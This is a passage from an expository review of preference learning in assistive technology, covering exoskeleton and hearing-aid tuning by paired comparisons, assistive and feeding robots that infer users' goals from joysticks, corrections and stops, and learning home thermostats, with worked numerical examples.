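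Participants also chose similar settings when they repeated the search, with a mean standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres in torque and 1.5 per cent of the gait cycle in timing. Across all participants, preferences ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres and from 54.1 to 59.2 per cent of the cycle. One person's variation was therefore about a seventh of the range between people for torque but almost a third for timing, so the case for personalising torque is clearly stronger. According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), height and weight did not affect the preferred settings, although experts commonly use both for tuning.

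Ung Hee Lee and colleagues, in *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), added the shape of the rise and fall in torque to the settings being tuned. They went back to comparing pairs because a grid cannot show four settings at once. Their program makes small variations on a good profile, and a neural network trained on data from the grid study ranks them. The wearer compares the top-ranked variation with their current favourite and keeps whichever they prefer. Most participants were choosing the same profile repeatedly by the 45th of 50 choices, according to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*.

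The researchers then paired each final profile with ten random but plausible ones. The 13 participants each went through the procedure three times, and on average they chose the final profile 88 per cent of the time. Google's research company X helped fund the work, and an Alphabet spinoff, Skip, has licensed the concept, so the sponsors had a commercial interest in the outcome.

Random settings are easy to beat, both for Lee's program and for LineCoSpar. A manufacturer deciding whether to build in 50 questions would want to know whether the tuned profile beats a good default, such as the average of earlier users' favourites. Where people differ as little as they do in ankle timing, the default might do almost as well.

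Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, gave 11 healthy people a thumbstick to tune four timings of a hip exoskeleton. They took 10.9 minutes on average and tried a median of about 30 settings, for about 19 seconds each. They changed only one timing at a time in 97.5 per cent of cases. Searching this way is natural but can get stuck. If assistance feels better only when two timings move earlier together, moving either one alone will feel worse and the person will move it back. The researchers suggest giving users more guidance, and LineCoSpar's slanting lines would be one way to provide it.

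In other recent work on hip exoskeletons, an algorithm does the search. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) describes a program that learns a reward function from pairwise comparisons of torque profiles and adjusts the assistance in real time. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) combines comparisons and search in a similar way.

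### Comfort and energy

Engineers more often tune exoskeletons to reduce the wearer's energy use, which they estimate from breathing while an algorithm adjusts the settings. This measure is objective, but breathing responds slowly and the measurements are noisy, so the sessions are long. Long sessions are hard on older people and those who have difficulty walking.

Schäfer and colleagues measured energy use after participants had tuned the exoskeleton for preference alone. Walking with the preferred settings took 16.6 per cent less energy than walking with the exoskeleton switched off. Allowing for the device's weight, they estimate a saving of 13.1 per cent over walking without it. This is in the middle of the range for hip exoskeletons, so participants who tuned for preference did about as well as many who tuned for energy use.

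The preferred settings were not at a clear energy optimum, however. Moving any of the four timings by up to 8 per cent of the stride made no significant difference to the energy saved. If energy use changes this little around a good setting, a wearer can choose by comfort and use almost no extra energy, so agreement between the two objectives is weak evidence of what the wearer was trying to achieve.

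Wearers may be unable to judge their own energy use. In *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022) tested ten wearers of ankle exoskeletons to measure how large an energy saving has to be before people notice it. Elliott Rouse, who worked on all three ankle studies, later told the University of Michigan that people are "very insensitive to changes in their own metabolic rate". He takes this as a reason to tune for what people can feel.

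That conclusion suits someone who walks only short distances, such as to the shops. A 5 per cent energy saving that a hiker cannot feel in a 19-second trial may still leave them less tired after four hours. As with the speed of an interface, the device could measure energy use itself and ask the user only about the trade-off with comfort.

The question hardly arises for Atalante, because the machine does the walking. Tucker and colleagues recorded energy use in the CoSpar study and found that it did not predict preference. With LineCoSpar they looked for a mechanical explanation instead. One measure scored dynamic gaits higher, in which the body tips forward into each step, and another scored static gaits higher, in which the weight stays over the supporting foot. Neither measure would have worked as an objective for both the first and fifth users. The dynamic measure predicted all of the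 first user's choices but only one in eight of the fifth user's, while the static measure predicted half of the first user's choices and all of the fifth user's.

None of these comparisons tests assistance against no assistance, so a wearer can pick the best of 30 settings and still prefer to walk without help. Schäfer and colleagues had participants rate how much they felt in control of their own walking, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 with the exoskeleton switched off and 0.49 with their preferred assistance. A tuning program should therefore sometimes offer "off" as one of the two options.

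### Prosthetic knees and ankles

An artificial leg has to support its user's weight, which makes stability more important. *Control of Powered Ankle-Foot Prostheses on Compliant Terrain* (2025) describes tests on ground that gives way underfoot. On one such surface, a stiffer ankle consistently made walking more stable for two of the participants. The paper also reports that another group measured which ankle stiffness users prefer and trained a model to predict it accurately. It recommends considering the ground, stability and comfort together, which again requires somebody to decide how to weigh them.

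For powered knees, researchers have tried to automate the tuning that experts do by hand. *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* (2026) is a feasibility study of reinforcement learning for this purpose, on a knee that is already on sale. Such a program needs a number to improve, for example

cost = w₁ × (knee error)² + w₂ × (asymmetry)²,

where knee error is the deviation from a typical bending pattern and asymmetry is the difference between the two legs.

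An engineer can try to infer the weights from recorded walking instead of asking for them. Suppose a wearer could walk with a knee error of 2 and an asymmetry of 4, or with a knee error of 4 and an asymmetry of 1, and settles into the second pattern. If they are minimising this cost, then 16w₁ + w₂ is at most 4w₁ + 16w₂, so w₂ is at least 0.8 times w₁. More walking data would narrow the range.

The inference holds only if the wearer could have walked either way. Someone with weak hips, or who does not yet trust the knee, may walk unevenly because they have no alternative. The calculation would then count the limp as a goal, and the knee would adapt to preserve it. Comparisons are safer here because the wearer has felt both options and can reject the familiar one.

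### Hearing aids at the clinic and at home

Clinicians usually start tuning a hearing aid with a formula that converts hearing test results into an amount of amplification at each pitch, but two people with the same results may want different sound. Hearing researchers have used paired comparisons for nearly half a century, according to *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification*, because the method is simple and relies little on listeners' memory for sounds.

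*Personalization of Hearing Aid Fitting Based on Adaptive Dynamic Range Optimization* describes a program that adjusts the comfortable target level in five frequency bands. If each band had only five possible levels, there would be 3,125 combinations and almost 5 million pairs, far too many to play to a listener. The program therefore uses inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward function to the listener's responses in a training session, and sets the targets accordingly.

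In a user study with ten people, listeners preferred the personalised version to the standard one by a factor of about ten. It did not impair their understanding of speech, which was a risk because people might choose a soft, pleasant sound that hides consonants. The comparison was again with a default, though a stronger one than a random setting. A formula that a clinician had adjusted after talking to the patient would be harder to beat.

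Few clinics tune hearing aids from comparisons. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* cites a survey of 251 audiologists in which 58 per cent set noise reduction to the manufacturer's default and 38 per cent relied on their own expertise, leaving 4 per cent for every other method. Comparisons take more time than an appointment allows. The paper also found that listeners fell into three clusters by how much noise reduction they liked. If a few questions could place a new patient in the right cluster, the clinic could offer one of three presets and skip most of the comparisons.

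Wearers can also compare settings at home, with the voices and background noise that matter to them. *Evaluation of nonlinear frequency compression* tested a feature that shifts high-pitched sounds down to pitches the wearer can hear. Each participant's hearing aids held two programs that differed only in this feature. Participants switched between the programs in daily life, kept a diary and reported which program they preferred overall, or that the two were the same.

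Unlike the exoskeleton studies, this was a field test, but it only decided between two programs and did not train a learning algorithm. The hearing aids also always started in the first program, so people who forgot to switch would have spent more time with it and might have preferred it because it was familiar. Starting in a random program each day would remove this bias. An algorithm that learned from the switching itself would face another bias, because people are most likely to switch when they are hearing badly, and the program they leave may not be the cause.

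### Changes of speed, load and experience

A setting that suits a stroll may not suit a brisk walk, but repeating 50 comparisons at every speed would be tedious. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, reuse answers from one condition in another. Their Gaussian process multiplies the similarity between settings by the similarity between conditions, such as walking speeds. With the length scale from their simulations, an answer counts almost fully at a speed a quarter of the range away (a correlation of 0.88), but hardly at all from one end of the range to the other (0.14).

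They tested this on recorded answers from nine healthy adults wearing ankle or elbow exoskeletons. With five trials in each condition, the estimates for the ankle correlated at 0.72 with those from each person's full data, compared with 0.64 when the program learned each condition separately. For the elbow, the figures were 0.53 and 0.48. The researchers estimate that sharing answers across conditions reduced the number of trials needed for the same accuracy by 37 per cent for the ankle and 17 per cent for the elbow. In simulations where preferences at neighbouring speeds were unrelated, sharing answers made the estimates worse. The program did not choose any settings for these wearers while they walked, so its benefit in live tuning is untested.

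Wearers' preferences also change with use. In the study by Ingraham and colleagues, newcomers wanted more torque as the experiment went on, and people who knew the technology wanted more than newcomers did. The newcomers may have learned to use the torque or stopped being wary of it. Either way, a device tuned to their preferences from the first few minutes would have given them less help than they soon wanted.

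People take longer to adapt to an exoskeleton than most experiments last. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people's energy use kept falling with training until they had walked for about 109 minutes, spread over several days. In another study they cite, two half-hour training sessions in the preceding fortnight improved the energy saving by a further 8.6 per cent. The participants in Schäfer and colleagues' own study were new to exoskeletons and chose their settings in 11 minutes.

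Older people may need even more time to adapt. *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* reports that older adults walked faster and used less energy with optimised ankle assistance, but were still trying out ways of walking with it when the study ended. Their best settings also seemed to differ from those of younger adults, so a default based on student volunteers may not suit them.

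A program can allow for adaptation by giving old answers less weight. CoSpar's model already permits this, because each comparison can have its own noise level. A program could also treat hours of wear as a condition, like speed, in the model that Baek and colleagues use. An answer from the first hour would then carry a lot of weight in the second hour but little after a month.

Reweighting old answers is not enough if the wearer never feels the alternatives, as with the household that never tries a cooler bedroom. If a new wearer rejects strong assistance on the first day, the device should offer it again after a week or two of wear, even though the estimated reward for that setting is low.

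## Learning from how people operate and correct assistive robots

People give a robot arm information whenever they steer it with a joystick, nudge it away from their face or switch it off, without having to answer a question. A robot that learns from these actions could skip many of its questions, which would help users who tire easily. But people's actions depend on both what they want and what they are able to do, and the robot observes only the actions.

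### Actions as noisy choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all these actions as choices. Their model needs a set C of options that the person could have chosen. It also needs a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour, because a push or a button press has no reward of its own. If the reward function is r, the probability that the person chooses option c is

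P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. With two options, this is the usual formula for noisy comparisons, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. The robot starts with a probability P(r) for each possible reward function and updates it after each choice by Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) P(r) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

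| Action | What the person could have done instead | Behaviour that the action stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one of two clips | Picked the other | The movement in the clip |
| Demonstrating a movement | Demonstrated any other | The demonstrated movement |
| Pushing the arm | Pushed it by another amount | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching the robot off | Let it carry on | The path so far, then standing still |

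Even shoes lined up by the door are evidence about rewards in this model, because somebody took the trouble to arrange them.

Jeon and colleagues warn that the set of options, C, is easy to get wrong when nobody has written it down. With the wrong set, a prosthetic knee could treat a limp as a goal. Likewise, if a woman with a stiff shoulder guides a robot arm around a table in a wide arc, the robot will infer that she likes wide arcs unless C excludes the paths her shoulder doesn't allow.

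### Inability mistaken for preference

Errors in β have similar effects. Suppose a robot arm stands in front of two cups, A and B, and initially gives them equal probability of being the one the user wants. The user's first three joystick inputs all point towards A. If the robot assumes that 90 per cent of inputs point towards the right cup, its belief in A becomes

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.729 / 0.730 = 99.9 per cent.

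If the user has a tremor and only 60 per cent of their inputs are accurate, it should be

0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 = 77 per cent.

The robot is almost certain, but it would be wrong nearly one time in four in this situation. To be at least 95 per cent sure, it needs two more inputs towards one cup than towards the other if the user is 90 per cent accurate, and eight more towards one than the other if the user is 60 per cent accurate.

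Both calculations also assume that errors are independent. If a single spasm produced all three inputs, they provide no more evidence than one input would, and the belief in A should be 60 per cent.

An impairment that pulls in one direction causes a worse problem. Suppose cup A is on the right and cup B is on the left. The user pushes right 90 per cent of the time when they want A, but also 80 per cent of the time when they want B, because pushing left is hard. If both cups start out equally likely, three pushes to the right should raise the belief in A to only 59 per cent. A robot that assumes errors are equally common in both directions will grow more confident in A as it collects data, even when the user wants B, because most pushes still go right. If it stores the result as a lasting preference, it may bring cup A every morning to someone who cannot easily steer it away.

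Separating a user's ability from their preferences requires some inputs whose purpose is already known. The robot could ask the user to steer towards a marked cup 30 times and count the errors in each direction. Even then, the estimate for someone who is 60 per cent accurate would typically be off by about nine percentage points. It would also go out of date. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help with eating. Participants expected their preferred way of controlling a robot to vary with their energy during the day and to change as their medical conditions changed.

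### Stops, silence and teaching

In Jeon and colleagues' model, switching a robot off means that standing still is better than whatever the robot was about to do. But people also stop robots for reasons unrelated to the robot's plan. For *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues worked with a man with quadriplegia to list what can go wrong during a meal. The user might cough, get drawn into a conversation, no longer want the bite or press a button by accident. A robot that treated a stop during a coughing fit as evidence against its path might avoid a good approach to the mouth from then on.

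A lack of correction is just as ambiguous. Suppose half of all users mind an arm passing close to their face. Those who mind push it away 80 per cent of the time, and those who don't mind push it 5 per cent of the time for other reasons. If a user does not push, the chance that they mind drops from 50 per cent to 17. But if the user is so weak that they could manage a push only 10 per cent of the time when they mind, the chance is still 49 per cent. A robot that uses the first calculation for this user will conclude that they probably don't mind, when they may just be unable to push.

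People may also act to teach the robot, for instance by exaggerating a push. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, studied whether a robot should allow for this. If the robot expects exaggeration and gets an ordinary push, it may infer that the person hardly cares. Milli proved that when the human and robot share the same reward, it is more robust to assume that the person is simply pursuing that reward. Experiments with human data also favored this assumption.

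Temptation is harder to handle because someone who is trying to eat less sugar may still ask a feeding robot for cake whenever there is cake on the plate. Milli shows that a robot that models the person as fully rational cannot learn from such choices what the person wanted beforehand. A robot can learn this by asking the person in advance to compare whole menus, such as a plate with cake and a plate without it.

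### Sharing control

A robot can use its guess about the user's goal straight away by blending its own movement with the user's:

movement = (1 − α) × user's input + α × robot's action.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the robot's share of control. Many designs raise it as the robot becomes more confident. This can help a wheelchair user who keeps clipping the door frame, because the robot makes the small corrections that the user can't make by hand. But the user may be steering left to talk to somebody beside the door, in which case the robot's correction overrides what the user wants.

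Suppose the robot is confident that the user wants cup A and sets α to 0.8. The user wants B and pushes the joystick as far as it will go towards B, but the arm still moves towards A at 60 per cent of full speed. Keeping α below 0.5 would guarantee that a full push overrides the robot. However, someone who can push the joystick only 30 per cent of the way could override the robot only if α were below 0.23, so a limit chosen for stronger users can leave weaker ones unable to do so. Scaling the input to each user's own strongest push would fix this.

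A user and a robot can also share control without blending their commands. A robot arm can move in more ways than a joystick can, so users usually have to switch between modes, controlling height in one and rotation in another. With adaptive control, software predicts which combination of movements will be useful next and assigns it to the joystick, while the user decides whether and how far to move. A wrong prediction gives the user an unhelpful direction but doesn't move the arm against their will. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues tested this approach on its intended users, running 81 trials of an everyday task with 24 people who have limited use of their arms. They included three input devices, which is important because a method that suits a joystick may not suit someone who steers with their head.

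Some interfaces learn from users' signals that something has gone wrong. Suppose a camera estimates where a man is looking, and a robot reaches for the object nearest that point. He holds his head at an angle, so the estimate is always too far left. When he looks at the cup, the robot reaches for the plate, and he presses a cancel button. The program uses these cancellations to estimate how likely he is to cancel each action, given what the camera records, and chooses the action he is least likely to cancel. After enough cancellations, the robot reaches for the cup when the camera estimates that he is looking at the plate.

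This corrects for his posture without a separate calibration session and can adapt if his posture changes. But if pressing the button is tiring, he may cancel only serious mistakes, and the program will count the rest as successes. Low expectations have a similar effect. In Jeon and colleagues' model, disapproval means the robot did worse than the person expected, so someone who has come to expect little may stop objecting.

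### Acting before the goal is certain

In reward learning, a robot usually infers a reward function first and then acts on it. An assistance game combines these two stages. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a human and an assistant act to maximise a shared reward. The assistant does not know the reward at the start and has to learn about it from what the human does, so its plans can include asking, waiting or keeping several possibilities open.

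Suppose that bringing the right cup is worth 10, bringing the wrong one is worth −10, and asking the user has a penalty of 1 but always reveals which cup they want. Asking is then worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the robot is 77 per cent sure that the user wants A, reaching for A is worth 0.77 × 10 − 0.23 × 10 = 5.4, so it should ask. It should reach without asking only if it is more than 95 per cent sure. While it waits for an answer, it can move the arm to a point between the two cups, which saves time whichever the user wants.

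At a belief of 99.9 per cent, reaching for A appears to be worth almost 10, so a robot that has overestimated the user's accuracy will not ask. Planning under uncertainty therefore doesn't protect users whose abilities the robot has misjudged. Milli points out that an assistance game still needs a model of how a person's actions relate to the reward.

Assistance games are also hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero*, the few earlier experiments used small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons, and the unknown part of the reward had around ten or fewer possible values. Its own method handles an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values, which is much closer to the variety of real people's goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) explains that such methods work well in practice but have no proof of optimality, and that finding the best pair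 of strategies is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. It proposes learning procedures for a narrower class, communication games, in which one player's behaviour changes more steadily than the other's. This would be useful in an assistive robot because, if the robot keeps changing how it interprets a nod while the user keeps changing how they nod, neither can rely on what they have learned.

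A robot can also help without inferring a reward, by increasing the user's ability to affect what happens. Researchers call this ability empowerment. When every action has a predictable result, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the user can bring about. If someone can reach two of the eight items on a tray, their empowerment is 1 bit. A robot that turns the tray so they can reach all eight raises it to 3 bits, without having to know which item they want.

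With this method, the robot can't mistake inability for preference, because it doesn't infer preferences. But it needs to know what the user can reach, and it counts every outcome equally, so bringing a sharp knife within reach counts as much as bringing a drink. The measure also doesn't reward finishing a task. Someone who wants cup A lifted to their mouth would rather have that than a choice of eight items, so this kind of help suits preparing a table better than feeding.

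### Demonstrations first, then questions

When a robot needs a reward function, it can combine what it observes with questions to the user. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) start with demonstrations, in which the user moves the robot, and then ask the user to compare movements. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and update the probabilities of the weights after each demonstration and each answer.

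A demonstration gives information about many weights at once, while a choice between two movements gives at most one bit. But the robot can choose comparisons that target whatever it is still unsure about. Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations first is the most efficient order, because the robot can then use them to choose its questions. Milli also found that when a program was free to choose between the two, demonstrations were best early on and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning.

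The questions have to be ones a person can answer. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a self-driving car has to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, and every speed from 20 to 30 miles per hour is equally likely. A program that tries to halve the range might ask whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1. A person can't tell those two speeds apart, although another computer could answer the question.

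Bıyık and colleagues therefore choose the question with the largest information gain,

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the robot is about the answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the preferences they might have. ROIAL picks exoskeleton gaits on the same principle.

Suppose a speed's reward drops by 1 for every mile per hour away from the owner's favourite, and the owner answers according to the choice model with β = 1. The question about 24.9 and 25.1 gains less than 0.01 bits of information, because even an owner whose favourite speed is 20 would choose 24.9 only 55 per cent of the time. A question about 22 and 28 also divides the range at 25, but it gains about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. Calculating the gain takes about as much computing as the older method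 that produces the bad questions. Like the heating program, this method stops when another answer would not be worth the effort of getting it. In user studies with a robot arm, people preferred this approach to the alternatives.

The effort each kind of answer takes depends on the person. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes INQUIRE, a program that chooses whether to request a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a yes-or-no answer. It estimates how much it would learn from each and can also account for the effort involved. In tests with simulated users on four tasks, it learned more accurate reward functions than two methods that used a single kind of question or a fixed sequence. Because simulated users don't get tired, the designers had to assume how much effort each kind of answer would take.

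For many disabled users, a demonstration would be by far the most demanding way to answer. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), a man who already had a robot arm without any automation said he would need about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth. The study's semi-automatic robot took a minute and a half on average. His demonstration would also mostly show what the controls made possible. Even people who can demonstrate easily may not want a machine to copy them. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

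### Preferences in ordinary words

Comparisons can be exhausting too. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) tried three ways of asking ten adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave. The participants watched videos of the robot fetching things for a meal and answered questions about its speed, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stay.

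| Method | Average time | Amount of input |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Settings for 7 situations |
| Comparing pairs | Stopped at 30 min | About 41 of 153 comparisons |
| Commenting freely | 6 min 16 s | 4 to 226 words |

People found commenting much less demanding than comparing. They also found it slightly less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although it took two minutes longer. The comparison method was a weak baseline, however, because people had to compare every possible pair. A program that selected pairs carefully would need fewer comparisons, although Shankar and colleagues think even these would be too many for people with severe impairments.

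They use a language model to turn comments into behaviour. It first sorts each remark into categories from occupational therapy, such as a muscle weakness, a habit or a feature of the room. It then writes rules with reasons, for example that the robot should normally keep a medium distance but stay further away when it approaches from the user's side, because the user feels unsafe. Finally, it converts the rules into decision trees that a robot can follow. The program runs these steps ten times, and a second language model picks the version with the fewest structural faults.

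The attached reasons could help a robot distinguish inability from preference. One person may want a slow robot because their arms react slowly, and another because fast movements frighten them. Both would choose "slow" in a comparison. But after a month with the robot, the second person might be happy with a faster one, while the first would still need the slow one.

Shankar and colleagues also argue that comparisons are poor at capturing preferences that depend on context. In their example, someone prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. This is an interaction between two features, like the one between prompts and distress, although they present it as a case of circular preferences. An additive reward needs one extra term to represent the interaction, and a single remark might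 reveal that the term is missing.

Participants mostly agreed that the resulting settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the settings safe and faithful to what people had said. Two experts traced all 42 rules into the decision trees and found no errors. But the researchers did not run the rules on a robot or compare them with the settings from the questionnaire. The study shows that commenting is easy and that the software can follow the comments, but not that the robot would behave better than one set up with the four-minute questionnaire.

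The FEAST feeding robot, which people have used at real meals, also accepts requests in ordinary language. A language model translates each request into a change to the robot's routines, such as moving the arm out of the way after each bite. The model can make only certain kinds of change, and the software checks them for safety. Users can also invent their own gestures. One man with a spinal cord injury controls the robot around other people by holding his mouth open for a long time, because talking would trigger an ordinary open-mouth signal.

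Less evidence comes from people who need help with dressing. *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (2021) describes a user study of robots that feed people, fit their shoes and help them into a jacket. The robots used stated preferences about their actions, their speed and how much they talked. The participants were able-bodied and were asked, among other things, whether they saw benefits for people who depend on help. A fast robot may be pleasant for someone who can lift their arm into a sleeve but painful for someone with a stiff shoulder.

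### How much autonomy people want

Engineers often assume that a robot should do as much as possible by itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with ten people with mobility impairments, who ate pieces of fruit from a robot's fork. In the low-autonomy mode, the user chose which food to eat, how the fork should pick it up, when the robot should approach, and at what angle. In each of three other modes, the robot took over one of the last three decisions. Participants tried these three modes with and without a deliberate mistake by the robot.

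The ten participants showed no clear preference for handing over a decision, and doing so did not noticeably reduce their effort. The differences between modes were not statistically significant, but a sample this small can rule out only large effects. On average, participants said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30 per cent of the time and failing to deliver it to the mouth about 25 per cent of the time. None of them noticed when the robot waited five seconds too long.

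The design favoured user control in one respect, because the researchers had tuned the robot so that the user's choices would always succeed, while the automatic modes sometimes failed. Individual wishes also varied more than the averages suggest. One man wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything except its speed. Another proposed that the robot work alone until it failed and then ask him what to do.

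Users may care as much about who decides how a robot behaves as about how much it does by itself. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, participants rated robots with four levels of autonomy. A robot that users had programmed themselves largely preserved their sense of being in control, even though it then acted alone. When the stakes were high, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies, people gave more weight to direct control. Users may likewise feel more in control with a reward function they helped to write than with one a robot inferred from their joystick input without their knowledge.

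### Eating alone and in company

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had the same ten people eat alone and then with their caregivers. When they ate alone, they rated voice commands significantly higher than a web page on a tablet. When they ate with their caregivers, they rated the web page higher on most questions, since spoken commands could interrupt the conversation. They also tended to feel safer with a slower robot in company, when they were not watching it all the time, but this difference was not significant. A robot that learned someone's preferences only from meals eaten alone would therefore get some of them wrong at meals with other people.

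*Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts* (Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who are fed by caregivers, held to find out what makes shared meals difficult. Some enjoyed eating with others, but most preferred not to. One ate less in company because a full meal would take four times as long as everyone else's, and then ate again at home. Another felt rushed when a caregiver held the next forkful in front of his face. Several thought a robot would put less pressure on them.

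The interviews also show that natural signals can make poor commands. Caregivers often take an open mouth as a request for food, but one participant disliked sitting in a restaurant with his mouth open. The researchers' videos showed a robot mistaking a yawn for a request and a thoughtful pause for the end of a sentence. In these cases the person isn't choosing anything, so the model of noisy choices doesn't apply.

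*WAFFLE* (2025) describes a robot that uses wearable sensors to predict when someone is ready for the next bite. The user sets a threshold for how readily the robot acts on its predictions. Such a threshold can express a preference about two kinds of mistake. If approaching too early costs e and waiting too long costs w, the robot should approach when the probability that the person is ready exceeds

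e / (e + w).

If interrupting a conversation is as bad as a delay, the threshold is 50 per cent, and if it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent. Users can find a suitable setting by trying a few, without having to say how bad each mistake is, and can raise it when guests arrive. The initial evaluation compared the method with fixed intervals and an open-mouth signal, but its 15 participants had no motor impairments. People who have trouble chewing or swallowing may give different cues.

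Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, asked six people with disabilities to design their ideal robot for eating in restaurants, using software that turned their spoken descriptions into pictures. The participants wanted several ways to give the robot commands, and they wanted it to attract little attention, adapt to the other people at the table and do more than feed them. Using a real robot might change these preferences, but they include things that a reward function for delivering bites would leave out.

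### Meals outside the laboratory

*Lessons Learned* describes one of the most thorough tests of a feeding robot outside the laboratory. Five people with motor impairments and a community researcher (a disabled man who had helped develop the system) each used the robot to eat a meal of their choice on a university campus. The robot picked up food on 65 to 88 per cent of attempts, depending on the user. It brought the food to the right place every time for five of the six users and 94 per cent of the time for the other.

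A typical bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The researchers had to intervene one to ten times per meal. Still, participants generally reported more control and independence than when a caregiver fed them. They graded the system's ease of use from F to A+. The F came from a man who could already feed himself another way, so the robot added little for him.

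The community researcher then ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. He alternated between days in his wheelchair and days in bed, and the position of the plate, the lighting and the objects around him kept changing. At the start of each meal, he adjusted the positions where the arm would pause. Without his help, the robot picked up at least 80 per cent of bites in five of the ten meals and delivered at least 80 per cent in six. He took over the controls for many of the others.

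A learning program could easily have misinterpreted one of his solutions. When poor lighting interfered with the face detector, he didn't want the robot to approach his eyes by itself, and steering it to his mouth took many commands. He therefore moved the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth. This saved him effort while the detector wasn't working, and he might have wanted a different position as soon as it was fixed. A program that inferred rewards from his settings might have wrongly inferred that he liked the arm to rest there.

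The deployment also changed what he wanted. He had hoped to eat while working, but he writes by dictation, which he can't do while chewing, and he couldn't read while watching the robot. By the end of the week, he had decided that eating deserved his full attention. He liked the robot best at unhurried dinners. He also thought it would be reasonable for his caregivers to feed him if setting up the robot took too long, so the reward function would have to account for their time.

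In a similar test of FEAST, two disabled people each ate three meals at home, one alone, one in front of the television and one in company. They finished their meals with few interventions and reported little mental effort. Both felt more in control than with a human caregiver, and one found it easier to tell the robot what they wanted. But both had spent more than two years helping to develop the robot, and the man in the other home study had also helped develop his. They knew what they could ask for and had reasons to be patient. A newcomer might not know which settings to change, or that the robot could learn to avoid a bad approach to the mouth.

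## Heating systems that learn comfort and cost in real homes

Among self-managing systems, home heating has the fullest record of field tests. Researchers have followed households with learning thermostats for months, and manufacturers hold records of adjustments from tens of thousands of homes. The thermostat only has to pick a temperature, but that requires an estimate of how much comfort the household would give up to save money. The estimate matters most where energy prices change during the day, since few people want to check them every half hour.

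### A comfort term and a cost term

Shann and Seuken (2013), in *An Active Learning Approach to Home Heating in the Smart Grid*, designed a program that learns this trade-off. They write the user's utility as comfort minus cost:

u = a − b e^(−cT_out) (T_pref − T)² − p |T − T_out|.

Here T is the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and p the price of energy. The
value the user places on a room at their preferred temperature, T_pref, is a. How much they mind a deviation is measured by b, and c measures how much more they mind it when it is colder outside. The preferred temperature also shifts a little with the weather, as T_pref = T* + mT_out. The last term is the cost of heating, which grows with the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures because a house loses heat in proportion to that difference.

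Because the comfort term squares the deviation, the first degree of cooling costs the user little comfort and each further degree costs more. When the house needs heating, the best temperature is

T_best = T_pref − p e^(cT_out)/(2b).

Suppose it is 0°C outside and the user prefers 22°C, with b = 5. These are average values in Shann and Seuken's simulations.

| Price | Best temperature | Comfort lost | Heating cost | Total | Total at 22°C |
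|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21°C | 5 | 210 | 215 | 220 |
| 20 | 20°C | 20 | 400 | 420 | 440 |
| 30 | 19°C | 45 | 570 | 615 | 660 |

For someone who minds deviations half as much, the best reductions are twice as large, at 2, 4 and 6 degrees.

The program asks users what temperature they would like right now, given the current price and weather, so they never have to state b. It cannot tell from one answer whether someone likes cool rooms or wants to save money. At a price of 20, a person who prefers 22°C with b = 5 and a person who prefers 21°C with b = 10 both choose 20°C. At a price of 30, the first chooses 19°C and the second 19.5°C, so the program can tell them apart by asking at different prices.

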